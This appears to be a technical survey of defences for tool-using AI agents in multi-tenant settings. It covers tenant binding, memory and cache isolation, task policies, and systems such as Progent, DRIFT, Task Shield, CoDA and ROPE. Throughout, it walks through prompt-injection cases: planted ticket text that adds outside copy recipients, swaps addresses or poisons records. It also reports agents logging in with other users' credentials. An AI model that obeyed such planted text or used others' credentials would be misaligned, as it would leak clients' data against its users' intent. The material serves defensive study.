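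Both options can fail if the application keeps database connections open and shares them between requests, as programs often do to save time. If a connection still has the bookkeeper's scope when her colleague's request uses it, the colleague gets access to the bookkeeper's tenants, and nothing in the log looks wrong. The hotel system opens a new connection for each request, which added a median of 638 milliseconds over the network path in the tests. Resetting the scope each time a request reuses a connection would be much faster, but it would be safe only if the reset never failed.

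### The 57-fold slowdown and its repair

Moving the filter into the database can make queries very slow. A database index lets the system go straight to the rows with a given value, much as a book's index gives page numbers. For one tenant, the filter is a simple comparison, and the index works. An actor with several tenants needs a test of whether each row's tenant is in a set. The obvious ways to write that test put the tenant column inside a function:

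```
WHERE JSON_CONTAINS(@scope, CAST(team_id AS JSON))
```

The database can't look up the result of a function in an index of plain tenant numbers, so it goes through the whole index. The repair converts the set into a small temporary table and joins the main table to it:

```
JOIN JSON_TABLE(@scope, '$[*]' COLUMNS (t INT PATH '$')) AS s
  ON invoices.team_id = s.t
```

The tenant column is now alone on one side of the comparison, so the database can look up each permitted tenant in turn. On one large table with a scope of three tenants, the median query time fell by a factor of 57, from 5,781 milliseconds to 101. The old and new queries returned the same rows. The fix relies on an index on the tenant column, which about a fifth of the tables didn't have.

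The 57-fold figure compares two ways of writing a database view, so it doesn't measure the slowdown in the production system. The production module writes the permitted tenants directly into each query, and its queries slow down as the number of tenants grows. With 10 tenants, the median time was about 1.1 seconds. With 15, the database switched to a different way of running the query, and the time rose to 10 seconds. The views took 1.5 seconds with 20 tenants. The authors attribute the jump to a missing index, but they couldn't add one to the read-only copy they were measuring. The colleague with 40 clients would probably get the slower queries.

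### Binding the session to one tenant

The paper's formal security goal is weaker than its experiment might suggest. For any sequence of tool calls σ, including one that an attacker chooses, it requires:

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), over every tenant t in E(p)

The right-hand side is the same union that an injection could reach through the tenant parameter. For the bookkeeper, it contains both Birch and Cedar, so a system could meet the goal and still give the agent Cedar's invoices. Even without an attack, if `get_invoices(status="unpaid")` has no tenant parameter and the server filters on her whole entitlement, the result contains both clients' invoices.

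Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their goal doesn't confine a session to its intended tenant. In the experiment, the server did confine the agent to the hotel the user was working on, so the tool's lack of failures there is evidence for a limit stricter than the stated goal. For users with several tenants, a separate tool lists the permitted tenants, and the server checks the agent's choice against the entitlement. If the model can choose after it reads the ticket, the ticket can influence that choice, just as it could influence a tenant parameter.

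The firm therefore has to fix the tenant before the agent reads any untrusted text. It could do so like this:

1. The bookkeeper opens Birch's page in the application and starts the agent from there, so ordinary code knows which client she means.
2. The application exchanges her token for one that lists Birch as its only tenant.
3. The agent fetches the ticket. Each tool server takes the tenant from the token and returns only Birch's rows.
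4. When she wants to work on Cedar, she starts a new session with a new token and an empty context.

The planted request for Cedar's invoices now fails. For the colleague with 40 clients, the invoices within reach drop from 12,000 to 300. The filter now compares against a single value, which also avoids the slow set test. On the hotel system, the views took a median of 186 milliseconds with one tenant in scope.

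The new session needs an empty context. Otherwise, Birch's ticket could prompt the agent to request Cedar's invoices again, this time with a token that allows the call.

If she types only "deal with the latest ticket", code can look up the tenant in the ticket's database record, which shows whose support queue the ticket came through. A model shouldn't infer the tenant from the ticket's text. A stranger who writes to Birch's queue can then reach only Birch's data, whatever the ticket contains.

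Some legitimate tasks involve several tenants, such as listing every client's overdue invoices. The application could run a separate session for each client and have ordinary code combine the figures. That works for a list, but less well when the model has to compare different clients' documents. The firm could instead bind the session to a named set of clients, but then text from one client could expose the others' data.

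Binding has no effect on the copy to an outside address, because the invoice attached to that email belongs to Birch.

### Vector indexes

Agents often search documents through a vector index, which stores each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The ranking doesn't depend on who is allowed to read a passage, so a passage from Cedar's contract can be the best match for a question about Birch's.

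In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested this on OGX, an open-source agent framework they work on at Red Hat. They put 300 documents from three invented tenants in one index. Without a permission filter, 98 to 100% of queries aimed at another tenant's documents returned at least one of them. With the filter, none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections, which retrieved another tenant's data in 62 to 80% of cases without the filter and never with it. The high rates without the filter are unsurprising because the queries deliberately targeted the other tenant's subjects, but the filter worked in these tests regardless of what the prompt contained.

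Applying the tenant filter after the search can remove most of the results, because the search returns a fixed number of passages and, in a large index, nearly all of them may belong to other tenants. In the tests, nothing leaked, but the share of relevant passages that reached the top five fell from 100% with 100 passages in the index to 0.2% with 50,000. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

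Separate indexes avoid the problem, but a firm then has more indexes to run. *Building multi-tenant architectures for agentic AI on AWS* (Sempf and Golding, 2025), a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), covers both shared and separate designs. In the example in *Enforcing tenant isolation*, part of the same guide, each tenant has its own vector database. An MCP server uses the current tenant's identity to obtain credentials that open only that tenant's resources.

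### Agent memory

Some agents save notes from one session to use in later ones. Session binding is much less effective if these notes go into a shared store, because a session bound to Birch could retrieve something the agent saved while working on Cedar.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested agents with a store of 763 logins from 99 simulated users. When an agent needed to log in to an app, the notes it retrieved included another user's credential for that app in 84.7% of cases. Agents rarely used these credentials. DeepSeek's model did so in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in 3 of 60 with another.

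The results were much worse when the memory lacked the user's own credential and presented somebody else's as if it were the user's. Seven models then logged in as the wrong person in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each. None of these tests involved an attacker. Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, but much of it returned when the note named the wrong owner. So and colleagues treat these labels as a second layer behind access control. Of the arrangements they considered, only a separate store for each user stopped other people's credentials from reaching the agent.

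AWS added access rules to its agent-memory service in August 2026. A gateway in front of the memory store can limit each user or tenant to their own records, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026). One rule in AWS's documentation allows a request only if the user it names matches the user in the signed token.

The rule has to cover every way of reading the store. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that divided each tenant's agents into groups with different access. When an agent fetched a note by its identifier, the service checked the tenant but not the group, so an agent could read notes its group should not have seen. The developers fixed this a day after a test revealed it.

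### Caches

Once the tenant parameter is removed, a call for Birch's unpaid invoices is identical to a call for Cedar's. If a cache looks up earlier results by the tool's name and parameters alone, it can return Birch's invoices to Cedar. The cache has to store each result under the tenant from the token as well.

A semantic cache is harder to divide between tenants because it reuses a stored answer when a new request is merely similar to an earlier one. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) shows that an attacker on a shared cache can prepare an entry that matches another user's request. It reports attacks that replaced answers and attacks that changed which tool an agent called. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) concludes that adding a secret value to each user's cache keys, which separates exact-match caches, does not separate semantic ones. Each user or tenant needs a separate index.

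Companies that run models also reuse computation between prompts that begin with the same text, and the time saved can reveal what someone else wrote. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, describes an attack that used this sharing to reconstruct another user's prompt piece by piece. Checks on tool calls would not detect this attack. The review suggests turning off sharing between users, which means repeating some computation. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) proves that customers can't benefit from each other's cached content unless some information leaks.

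### The Asana fault

Asana, a project-management service, had a cross-tenant flaw in its MCP server in 2025. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana introduced the server at the start of May and took it offline from 5 to 17 June to fix the flaw, which could expose other organisations' data. An editor at SANS, a security training organisation, called it a logic flaw. Asana estimated that the flaw affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard (2025), and the exposed material included task details, comments and uploaded files.

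Fixing the server did not remove data that had already reached the wrong customers. Asana reset every connection and told customers to review what they had accessed. Its notice, quoted by UpGuard, also told them to "immediately delete any data that does not belong to your organization." Security Boulevard also advised customers to check AI-generated summaries, since a summary can preserve another company's data after the original result is gone.

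The official MCP SDK for TypeScript later turned out to have a related fault. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected when a server shared one connection object between several clients. As Docker's *CVE-2026-25536* explains, clients number their messages with a counter, so two clients can use the same number at once, and the server may send one client's result to the other. A tenant filter can't prevent this, because the query returns the right rows but the server delivers them to the wrong client. Tests with a single client would never show the fault, so developers need to run sessions for two tenants at the same time and check what each receives.

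## Limiting tool calls to the user's task

Binding the session to Birch stops the agent from opening Cedar's invoices, but the agent can still open every Birch record and email anyone. The bookkeeper's request needs far less. A task policy lists the calls allowed for one request, and the enforcement point refuses all others. The application writes the policy before the agent reads any tool result, so nothing in the ticket can influence it.

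### A policy for the bookkeeper's request

To turn her request for the Birch invoice into a policy, the application has to settle four things in advance:

- **Effects:** one email goes out, and nothing else changes.
- **Operations:** the agent may read a ticket, fetch an invoice, look up a contact and send an email.
- **Targets:** the ticket is the latest one, and the contact is the billing contact.
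- **Fixed values:** the email has no copy recipients.

In an invented notation, the policy could look like this:

```
allow read_ticket   when ticket = "latest"
allow get_invoice
allow get_contact   when role = "billing"
allow send_email    when to = the address from get_contact
                    and cc and bcc are empty
                    and attachment = the file from get_invoice
                    and this is the task's first email
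refuse everything else
```

The rules don't mention Birch because every call is already limited to Birch by the session's token. Nobody has looked up the billing contact's address yet, so the email rule specifies which lookup must supply it. The next section covers this kind of rule. SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, also starts from a limit based on the request, called an authorisation contract.

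This policy stops the planted requests that earlier checks let through. It blocks the copy to the outside address because the copy fields must be empty. It also blocks sharing the folder publicly, even if the firm lets its agents share folders, because no rule allows it for this task.

The ticket still determines which Birch invoice the agent fetches, so the agent could fetch the wrong one. The policy also doesn't restrict the body of the email, so planted text could get the agent to include a false statement about where to send payment.

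A developer can write such a policy by hand for a daily job. For free-form requests, most proposals have a model write the policy from the request and the tool descriptions. The model can misread the request, but an attacker who controls only tool results can't mislead it at this stage.

### Choosing the tools in advance

The least flexible policy is a list of allowed tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic form of isolation, in which the model commits to the tools a task needs and the system disables the rest. In the version known as Tool Filter, a model reads the request and picks the tools, and code removes the others before the agent starts, so no tool result can add them back.

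For the bookkeeper's task, Tool Filter would keep the ticket, invoice, contact and email tools and remove folder sharing. It wouldn't stop the copy to the outside address, because that uses the email tool. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) identifies Tool Filter's main weakness as ignoring parameters, which means it has to block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

However, Tool Filter can reduce token use. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent with the filter used 0.49 million tokens on a set of tasks, compared with 0.82 million for an agent with no defence, because the model had fewer tool descriptions to process.

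### Fixing the plan

A plan restricts the agent to particular calls. In the plan-then-execute pattern, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it, the model writes the list of calls before it reads any untrusted data, and the system runs only those calls. Their example is a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
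```

A planted calendar entry can't add a call to this plan or change the recipient, which the model had already set from the user's request. But the agent fills in the blank after reading the calendar, so the entry can change the email's text.

The bookkeeper's plan would have more blanks, including the invoice number and the recipient's address. If the model fills in the address after reading the ticket, text in the ticket can make it use a different one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter pattern in which the model writes a short program instead of a list. The program could pass the address directly from the contact lookup to the email function, so no model that has read the ticket would handle the address.

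A tool result can't add steps to a fixed plan, even when the task needs them. If the ticket gives the date of the invoice but not its number, the agent has to search by date. If the plan has no search step, the agent can't finish the task.

### Rules that can narrow automatically

Progent uses a list of rules much like the bookkeeper's policy. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its parameters, such as matching an exact value or a text pattern. Code applies the "forbid" rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent reads tool results.

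These changes are useful but risky. Suppose the first policy lets the agent email any address at Birch's domain. After the contact lookup, the model can propose restricting the rule to the billing contact's exact address. It could also follow an instruction in the ticket and propose a rule that allows folder sharing.

The 2026 version of Progent uses an SMT solver to distinguish these cases. This is a program that determines whether a logical statement can be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, the solver checks whether a proposed policy P′ satisfies:

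A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy allows only calls that were already allowed, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that without approval, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink. A tool result can prompt a request for wider permissions, but it can't grant them.

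The guarantee depends heavily on the first policy. If that policy allowed email to any address, a planted instruction could get the model to restrict the rule to the attacker's address. The solver would classify this change as a narrowing and apply it automatically. So the bookkeeper's agent needs a tight email rule from the start, even though nobody knows the exact address yet.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a user who accepts every request. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the result mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules. Without updates, the first policy cut the rate to 2.5%.

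Refusing every expansion was safer than approving every one, and manual review brought the attack success rate to zero. The reviewer in that test was assumed to have strong security awareness, which many users lack. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have fairly few decisions to make.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still relies on a model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results when it updates the policy. The solver resolves this problem only if a person or a fixed rule can refuse expansions of the policy, not if they are approved automatically.

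### A plan that can change

DRIFT starts with a plan but lets the agent depart from it. Before the agent reads anything, a model writes the expected sequence of functions and a checklist for their parameters. Code compares each call with both. A call that departs from the expected sequence is handled according to the type of function, which a model has classified from its description:

1. If the function only reads data, DRIFT allows the call.
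2. If the function changes data or contacts a third party, another model judges whether the call still serves the request.
3. If the judge approves, DRIFT runs the call and adds it to the plan. If not, it asks the user.

The judge receives the request, the original sequence and the current sequence, but not the tool results, so text in the ticket can't reach it directly. The ticket can still affect which call the agent proposes, and an approved call widens the policy. A judge given little more than function names may also approve a second email because the task already involves sending one.

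Allowing every read is convenient but relies on other checks. Without the session binding, DRIFT would classify fetching Cedar's invoices as a harmless departure from the plan and allow it, and the invoices would then be in the agent's context when it wrote its email.

DRIFT also has a model scan each tool result and mark any instructions that conflict with the user's request. Code then removes those instructions before the agent sees the result. This is partly meant to stop attacks that need no unusual tool call, such as a hotel review that gets the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its answer.

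Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Set-up | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Plan that can change, with planted instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan blocked most attacks but prevented the agent from doing about a third of the work it could otherwise do. Letting the plan change recovered most of that work but let some attacks through. The two approaches performed similarly on tasks of up to two calls, but success with fixed plans fell sharply from three calls onwards. The bookkeeper's task takes about four calls, which is in the range where fixed plans did worse.

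The model that scans tool results is exposed to planted text. Li and colleagues tried two kinds of attack on it, and each raised the success rate by less than one percentage point.

### Asking a model whether each call serves the task

Task Shield has no written list of permitted calls. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, replace the question "Is this harmful?" with whether an action serves the user's goals. A model extracts the instructions in the user's messages, and then scores each call the agent proposes from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each of them. If u₁ to uₙ are the user's instructions, Task Shield blocks a call c only when:

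score(c, u₁) + … + score(c, uₙ) = 0

This threshold is lenient. Sending the copy to the outside address involves emailing a Birch invoice, which is close to what the bookkeeper wanted, so the call goes through if the model scores it even 0.1. The code enforces the score, but the model assigns it, so in practice the model sets the policy anew at every call.

The model also uses earlier tool results to score a call. Jia and colleagues have good reason to include them, because if a user says "Complete my to-do list", only the list shows whether paying an electricity bill is part of the task. However, an attacker can also use tool results to justify an unauthorised call. For example, the attacker could write in a ticket that Birch's billing process requires sending a copy to the outside address. Both the agent and the model checking it would read that claim.

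On GPT-4o, Task Shield cut the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest standard attack from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised utility under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. The attack used fixed wording that nobody had adapted to Task Shield. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested, including some that relied on a model's judgement. The 2.1% rate is therefore weak evidence that Task Shield would stop an attacker who can keep rewriting the ticket.

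### Applying the policy while the model writes the call

An enforcement point usually checks a complete call and then allows or refuses it. CoDA, by Cardei and colleagues, instead prevents the model from writing an unauthorised call. It works with diffusion language models. Most language models write one token after another, but diffusion models start from masked or random tokens and refine the whole output over many steps.

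At each step, CoDA does the following:

1. The model estimates how likely each possible token is at every position.
2. Code takes the most likely tokens as a draft and finds the parts that the policy covers, such as the tool name and the recipient.
3. Code suppresses tokens that would produce a forbidden value, while keeping the probabilities as close as possible to the model's own.
4. The model continues from the corrected probabilities.

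The code has to check complete values. If the policy allows "Alice" and "Bob", and the model splits them into "Al-ice" and "B-ob", a rule for individual tokens could let through "Al-ob". CoDA prevents this by storing the permitted values as a tree of valid token sequences. When it corrects a tool name, it can also make the model regenerate the parameters, because the original ones may belong to the tool the model first chose.

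The policy comes from the request alone and stays fixed throughout the task. In one example, a user asked for a refund to a stated account number, and Claude Opus 5 wrote a policy that allowed only a transaction lookup and a payment to that account. Writing a policy took five to nine seconds on average and cost about one to four US cents, depending on the model.

Cardei and colleagues compared policies that models wrote in one attempt with "oracle" policies, which people had checked and revised over several rounds. The attacker could rewrite the planted text up to 100 times per scenario and see how the defended agent responded. With DiffusionGemma as the agent, the attack success rates were:

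| AgentDojo tasks | No policy | Oracle policies | Model-written policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for the oracle policies show that enforcement works when the policy is right, but not how well it would work in ordinary use. Cardei and colleagues themselves treat these policies as an upper bound. With a smaller agent, LLaDA-2 Mini, attacks got past model-written policies in 8.3% to 13.9% of Banking cases. With policies written by two of the three models, attacks also succeeded in 3.7% of Slack cases, although the paper's text gives zero for everything except Banking.

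The paper also reports results from applying the same oracle policies only at the final step. With DiffusionGemma, this blocked nearly as many attacks, but utility under attack fell from 66.7% to 35.5% on Slack and from 44.4% to zero on Banking. Correcting the call early therefore seems to help mainly by letting the agent complete more work. This comparison doesn't show that CoDA is better than an ordinary enforcement point, which refuses a bad call and lets the agent try again. CoDA requires control over how the model generates text, so a firm that uses a hosted model can't add it by itself.

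### When the user delegates the action

Banking may be the weak spot because its requests sometimes refer to a file for important values instead of stating them, as in the bill payment that the NOMOS gate blocked. CoDA's check on payment recipients then has no value to enforce, so it switches off. For the Travel and Workspace tasks, CoDA instead withholds the action until an approved field in a tool result supplies the missing value. This is safer, but the work stops if no such field exists.

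The problem is worse when the request leaves out the action. Suppose the bookkeeper types "do what John's email says". In the email, John, her manager, asks her to send Birch's March invoice to Birch's new auditor and gives the auditor's address.

Suppose a user asks an agent to do what John's email asks. A policy written from her request can allow the agent to find and read the email, but it can't list the next call because she hasn't said what it is. If the policy allows nothing further, the agent can't do the work she asked for, and if it allows whatever the email requires, it must allow almost every tool and recipient. The ordinary distinction between instantiation and expansion doesn't help much, because the email adds an action, a target and a recipient, all of which she authorised without knowing what they were.

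Li and colleagues found six requests like this in AgentDojo and tested them with GPT-4o-mini. With no defence, the agent completed 25.7% of its attempts. With DRIFT it completed 17.8%, and with CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program, it completed none. The test used only six tasks and a weak model, but one would expect CaMeL's result because its program is written before the email is read.

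Progent's answer is to ask for approval. The main example in Shi and colleagues' paper is a request to carry out the actions in Alice's email about her "TODOs for the week":

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading messages and posting to Slack, which is an expansion, and the user approves it.
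3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows automatically to that recipient.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model proposes a rule for this, that is also an expansion, and the user has to refuse it.

The solver treats both expansions the same way, so the user has to tell them apart. This is easiest when the agent has read only Alice's email, because every proposed permission should then match something she wrote. Later, the user may have to work out which of twenty messages a proposal came from.

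Having a judge make the decision creates a different problem. DRIFT's judge isn't given John's email, so it has little basis for deciding whether John asked for an invoice. Task Shield's judge gets the email, but it also gets any text that strangers have planted in other tool results.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes trusting the sender the user named. Before the agent reads any tool result, a model identifies the sources named in the request, here John, and picks a rule for each sensitive parameter. Code then labels each piece of content using the platform's records of where it came from. A stranger who signs an email as John doesn't get John's label, because the label depends on the authenticated sender. When the agent proposes to send the invoice, code checks that the recipient's address appears in John's email or another source the rule accepts.

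The rules stay fixed, but the set of acceptable values grows as the agent reads more from John. The agent can therefore send the invoice to the new auditor even if nobody listed that address in advance.

Ma and colleagues tested this on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, again with GPT-4o-mini. With no attack, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence, 36.7% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against ROPE. These results come from ROPE's own designers, but they suggest that tracking who wrote each message lets an agent complete many of the tasks it would fail under request-only policies.

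ROPE treats everything labelled as John's as trusted, including instructions from someone who takes over his account. If he forwards a stranger's message, the stranger's text also counts as his unless the labelling code can separate it. ROPE restricts values more than the order of calls, so an instruction planted elsewhere might still get the agent to send the auditor a different Birch document.

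Fixed rules can limit the damage. Progent lets an organisation set rules that no task policy can override. The bookkeeper's firm could use one to forbid email to any address that isn't in a client's customer record. The agent would then have to refuse John's request until somebody added the new auditor's address to the record.

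## Checking parameter values and their sources

A rule that lets the agent email only the addresses in a client's customer record checks one parameter of one call, the recipient. Attackers often need to change only one such value, because the task already requires the tool. Code outside the model can check three separate things about a value:

1. Is it well formed? A recipient should have the shape of an email address.
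2. Is it within the allowed limits? The firm might allow one recipient per email, or only certain domains.
3. Did it come from a source entitled to supply it? Birch's billing address should come from the customer record, whatever the ticket contains.

Suppose Birch's real billing address is `billing@birch.example`, and someone plants a different address in the ticket:

| Recipient | Where the agent got it | Well formed? | At Birch's domain? | Entitled source? |
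|---|---|---|---|---|
| `billing@birch.example` | Customer record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `billing@birch-accounts.example` | Ticket | Yes | No | No |
| `sam@birch.example` | Ticket | Yes | Yes | No |

The second address uses a domain that the attacker registered. It passes the first check and would pass most limits, because a firm that writes to clients, auditors and tax offices can't restrict all its email to one domain. Restricting this task's email to Birch's domain would block the second address but not the third, which belongs to a Birch employee who shouldn't see the invoices. Ma and colleagues make the same criticism of Conseca, an earlier system that restricts parameters with text patterns. A pattern can't distinguish a legitimate value from an injected one when both match it.

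The first two checks are still worth having. They use few resources, they catch mistakes as well as attacks, and the third check can't work unless the code compares values accurately.

### Checking the form

Developers describe a tool's parameters in a schema, and the enforcement point can refuse any call that doesn't fit it. Here is one for a tool that emails an invoice, in the widely used JSON Schema format:

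```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "to":         { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[^\\s,;@]+@[^\\s,;@]+$" },
    "invoice_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "body":       { "type": "string", "maxLength": 5000 }
  },
  "required": ["to", "invoice_id", "body"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The pattern for `to` allows exactly one address. If the schema required only a string, the model could write two addresses separated by a comma, and many mail programs would send the invoice to both.

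The last line rejects fields that the schema doesn't list. JSON Schema accepts extra fields by default, which is dangerous if the tool forwards everything it receives. If the mail service supports a `bcc` field, the model can add a hidden recipient while `to` remains correct.

Different strings can also refer to the same thing, so the code should normalise a value (convert it to a standard form) before comparing it. Suppose the firm forbids its agents to open a folder called "payroll", and the check looks for that exact text. If the model writes "Payroll", the check finds no match, and a file server that ignores capitalisation opens the folder.

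Too much normalisation can make different values look the same. Only some mail services ignore dots before the @ sign, so a check that removes them from every address could treat two people's mailboxes as one. The hotel system's token parser had a similar fault when it converted digits from other scripts. The tool should receive the normalised value that the code checked, because it might interpret the original differently.

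### Checking the limits

Numeric limits are simple to write but easy to get around if they apply only to single calls. With a limit of £5,000 per payment, an attacker who wants £20,000 can have the agent make four payments. The application therefore needs a limit on the total paid across calls. It also needs a minimum amount per payment, since a payment system might treat a negative amount as a transfer in the other direction.

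File paths and web addresses have an internal structure that a simple text comparison ignores:

| Rule | Value that passes | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Path starts with `/clients/birch/` | `/clients/birch/../cedar/ledger.csv` | Cedar's ledger, because `..` means the folder above |
| URL starts with `https://birch.example` | `https://birch.example.files.example/` | A site run by the owner of `files.example` |

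For paths, the code should work out the final location, following any links between folders, and then check that it is inside the permitted folder. For URLs, it should extract the host name and compare all of it with the permitted hosts. The check and the tool should use the same parser, because different parsers may extract different hosts from an unusual URL.

Where possible, the model should supply only an identifier, and the server should look up everything else. Suppose an email tool takes both an invoice number and the name of the file to attach. If the model names a different file, the tool could attach it even after a check confirms that the invoice is Birch's. If the tool takes only the invoice number, the server finds the file itself.

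The same approach works for recipients. With a call such as `send_invoice(invoice_id, contact_id)`, the model can only choose a contact who already has a record, not supply an email address. It could still choose the wrong contact, and John's request to email a new auditor would still fail. To support tasks like John's, the code has to accept some values that the agent reads and refuse others.

### How ROPE sets a rule for each parameter

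ROPE let the agent act on John's email by checking who wrote it. It starts with a table of sensitive parameters, which could cause harm if an attacker chose their values, such as the recipient of a payment or the path of a file to delete. Each has a default rule for where its value may come from. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the table from the tool descriptions, and the researchers reviewed it and kept it fixed.

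ROPE accepts values from three kinds of source:

- the user's request, along with account details that the platform maintains, such as the user's own email address
- content from a sender or other source that the user named, if the platform can authenticate it
- the user's own records, such as a log of completed orders.

A source must be hard to forge and authorised by the user. A cryptographically signed advertisement is hard to forge, but the user hasn't authorised it unless they asked for it.

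The rules come from a fixed vocabulary:

| Rule | Values it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | Values in the request | A new password |
| SOURCED | Values in the request or from a named source | The recipient of an email |
| RECORD | Values in the request or the user's records | An order to refund |
| CONST | One fixed value | An account the user specified |
| ONEOF | Any value in a fixed list | One of the user's repositories |
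| EXPLICIT | None, unless the router replaces this rule | A file to delete |
| DEST | Any file path outside password and system folders | Where to save a download |
| FREE | Any value | The wording of a message |

For each task, the steps are then:

1. A model called the router reads only the user's request, the table and trusted account details. It lists the sources the user named and replaces any default rule that doesn't suit the task.
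2. Code combines these replacements with the remaining defaults to produce the task's policy.
3. As tool results arrive, code labels each part with its origin.
4. When the agent proposes a side-effecting call, code compares each sensitive value with the text that its rule accepts. Read-only calls always go through.

The bookkeeper asked for an email to Birch's billing contact without giving an address, so the default SOURCED rule would refuse every outside recipient. The router could change the rule for `to` to RECORD, which would accept the address in the customer record. The copy fields would keep their default rule, and because she named no source for them, the planted outside address would fail. When a parameter holds a list, every item has to pass, so an attacker can't get a bad address through by adding it to several good ones.

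The labels depend on how the platform divides a tool result. An inbox is a set of separate emails, each with an authenticated sender. A web page or a file is a single block that anyone might have edited, so ROPE treats it as untrusted, even if the user named the file, unless the platform can trace all of it to an authenticated source. In an order history, the order numbers can count as the user's records, but the product descriptions can't, because sellers wrote them.

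### Matching the value

ROPE allows a call f(x) at step t only if every sensitive parameter p meets this condition:

xₚ ∈ Admₜ(m), where m is the task's rule for p

For PROMPT, SOURCED and RECORD, the set of admitted values is:

Admₜ(m) = { v : v occurs whole in some text c ∈ Cₜ(a), for some a ∈ A(m) }

A(m) is the set of source types that rule m accepts, and Cₜ(a) is all the text available from source type a by step t. For RECORD, A(m) contains the request and the user's records.

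Requiring a whole match prevents attackers from exploiting partial matches. Suppose the trusted text mentions `notevil.com`, and a planted instruction gets the agent to propose a download from `evil.com`. An ordinary text search would find `evil.com` inside `notevil.com` and allow the call. ROPE requires that the characters immediately before and after the match are not letters, digits or any of `. _ @ + - :`. It refuses this call because the character before the match is a "t".

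An attacker could also put a trusted name inside a longer one. If the trusted text names only `victim-repo`, the value `attacker/victim-repo` fails, because ROPE never splits the value the agent proposes.

Exact matching can also reject legitimate values. Taken literally, the rule would reject an address at the end of a sentence because a full stop follows it.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

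Ma and colleagues prove that every value ROPE admits under PROMPT, SOURCED or RECORD appears in a source of the permitted kind. A value whose only source is text an attacker could write can't reach a parameter with one of these rules. They also prove that rewording a planted instruction can't change the decision about a given value, because neither the router nor the matching code uses the wording of untrusted text. Rewording can still change which calls the agent proposes.

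The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The platform's labels are accurate, so an email labelled as John's came from John.
- The user's records contain only values from trusted sources.
- The table includes every side-effecting tool and every parameter that could cause harm.

The last assumption is easy to break. The tables for these tests list a payment's recipient as sensitive but not its amount, so a planted instruction could increase a payment the user requested. A numeric limit on the amount would at least cap the loss.

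The assumption about records can become false while the agent is working. Suppose the agent has a tool that updates customer records, and its email parameter accepts any value. Birch's ticket contains a message that gives an attacker's address as the new billing address. The agent copies it into Birch's record, then looks up the billing contact and proposes to send the invoice to that address. The RECORD rule would accept the address because it is now in a record.

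ROPE prevents this by restricting what the agent can write into any field that it will later trust. If R(w) is the rule for the parameter that writes to the field, and R(u) is the rule for any parameter that later uses the field, the deployment must ensure that, at every step:

Admₜ(R(w)) ⊆ Admₜ(R(u))

The platform may also write values it generates itself, such as order numbers. An email parameter with the RECORD rule needs an update tool that is at least as strict. SOURCED isn't strict enough, because it accepts values from John's email that RECORD would refuse. Otherwise, an address accepted only because one request named John could be accepted in later tasks unrelated to him.

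### What the guarantee leaves open

ROPE checks where a value appears, but not whether it is the right value for the task. If Birch's customer record contains addresses for both the billing contact and a former employee, a planted instruction could get the agent to use the former employee's. The attacker can't introduce a new address this way, which limits the damage, but the invoice could still go to someone who shouldn't have it.

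ROPE does not restrict free text, such as the content of messages. In one test, the user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague called Alice. The article contained an instruction to send Alice a link, and the agent sent it in a separate message. ROPE allowed the call because the user had named Alice.

ROPE can also refuse correct values. Suppose the customer record stores the two halves of an email address in separate fields. The agent joins them correctly, but ROPE refuses the full address because it doesn't appear anywhere in the record. Something similar happened in ten test runs, where the agent worded a value such as an event title differently from the accepted version.

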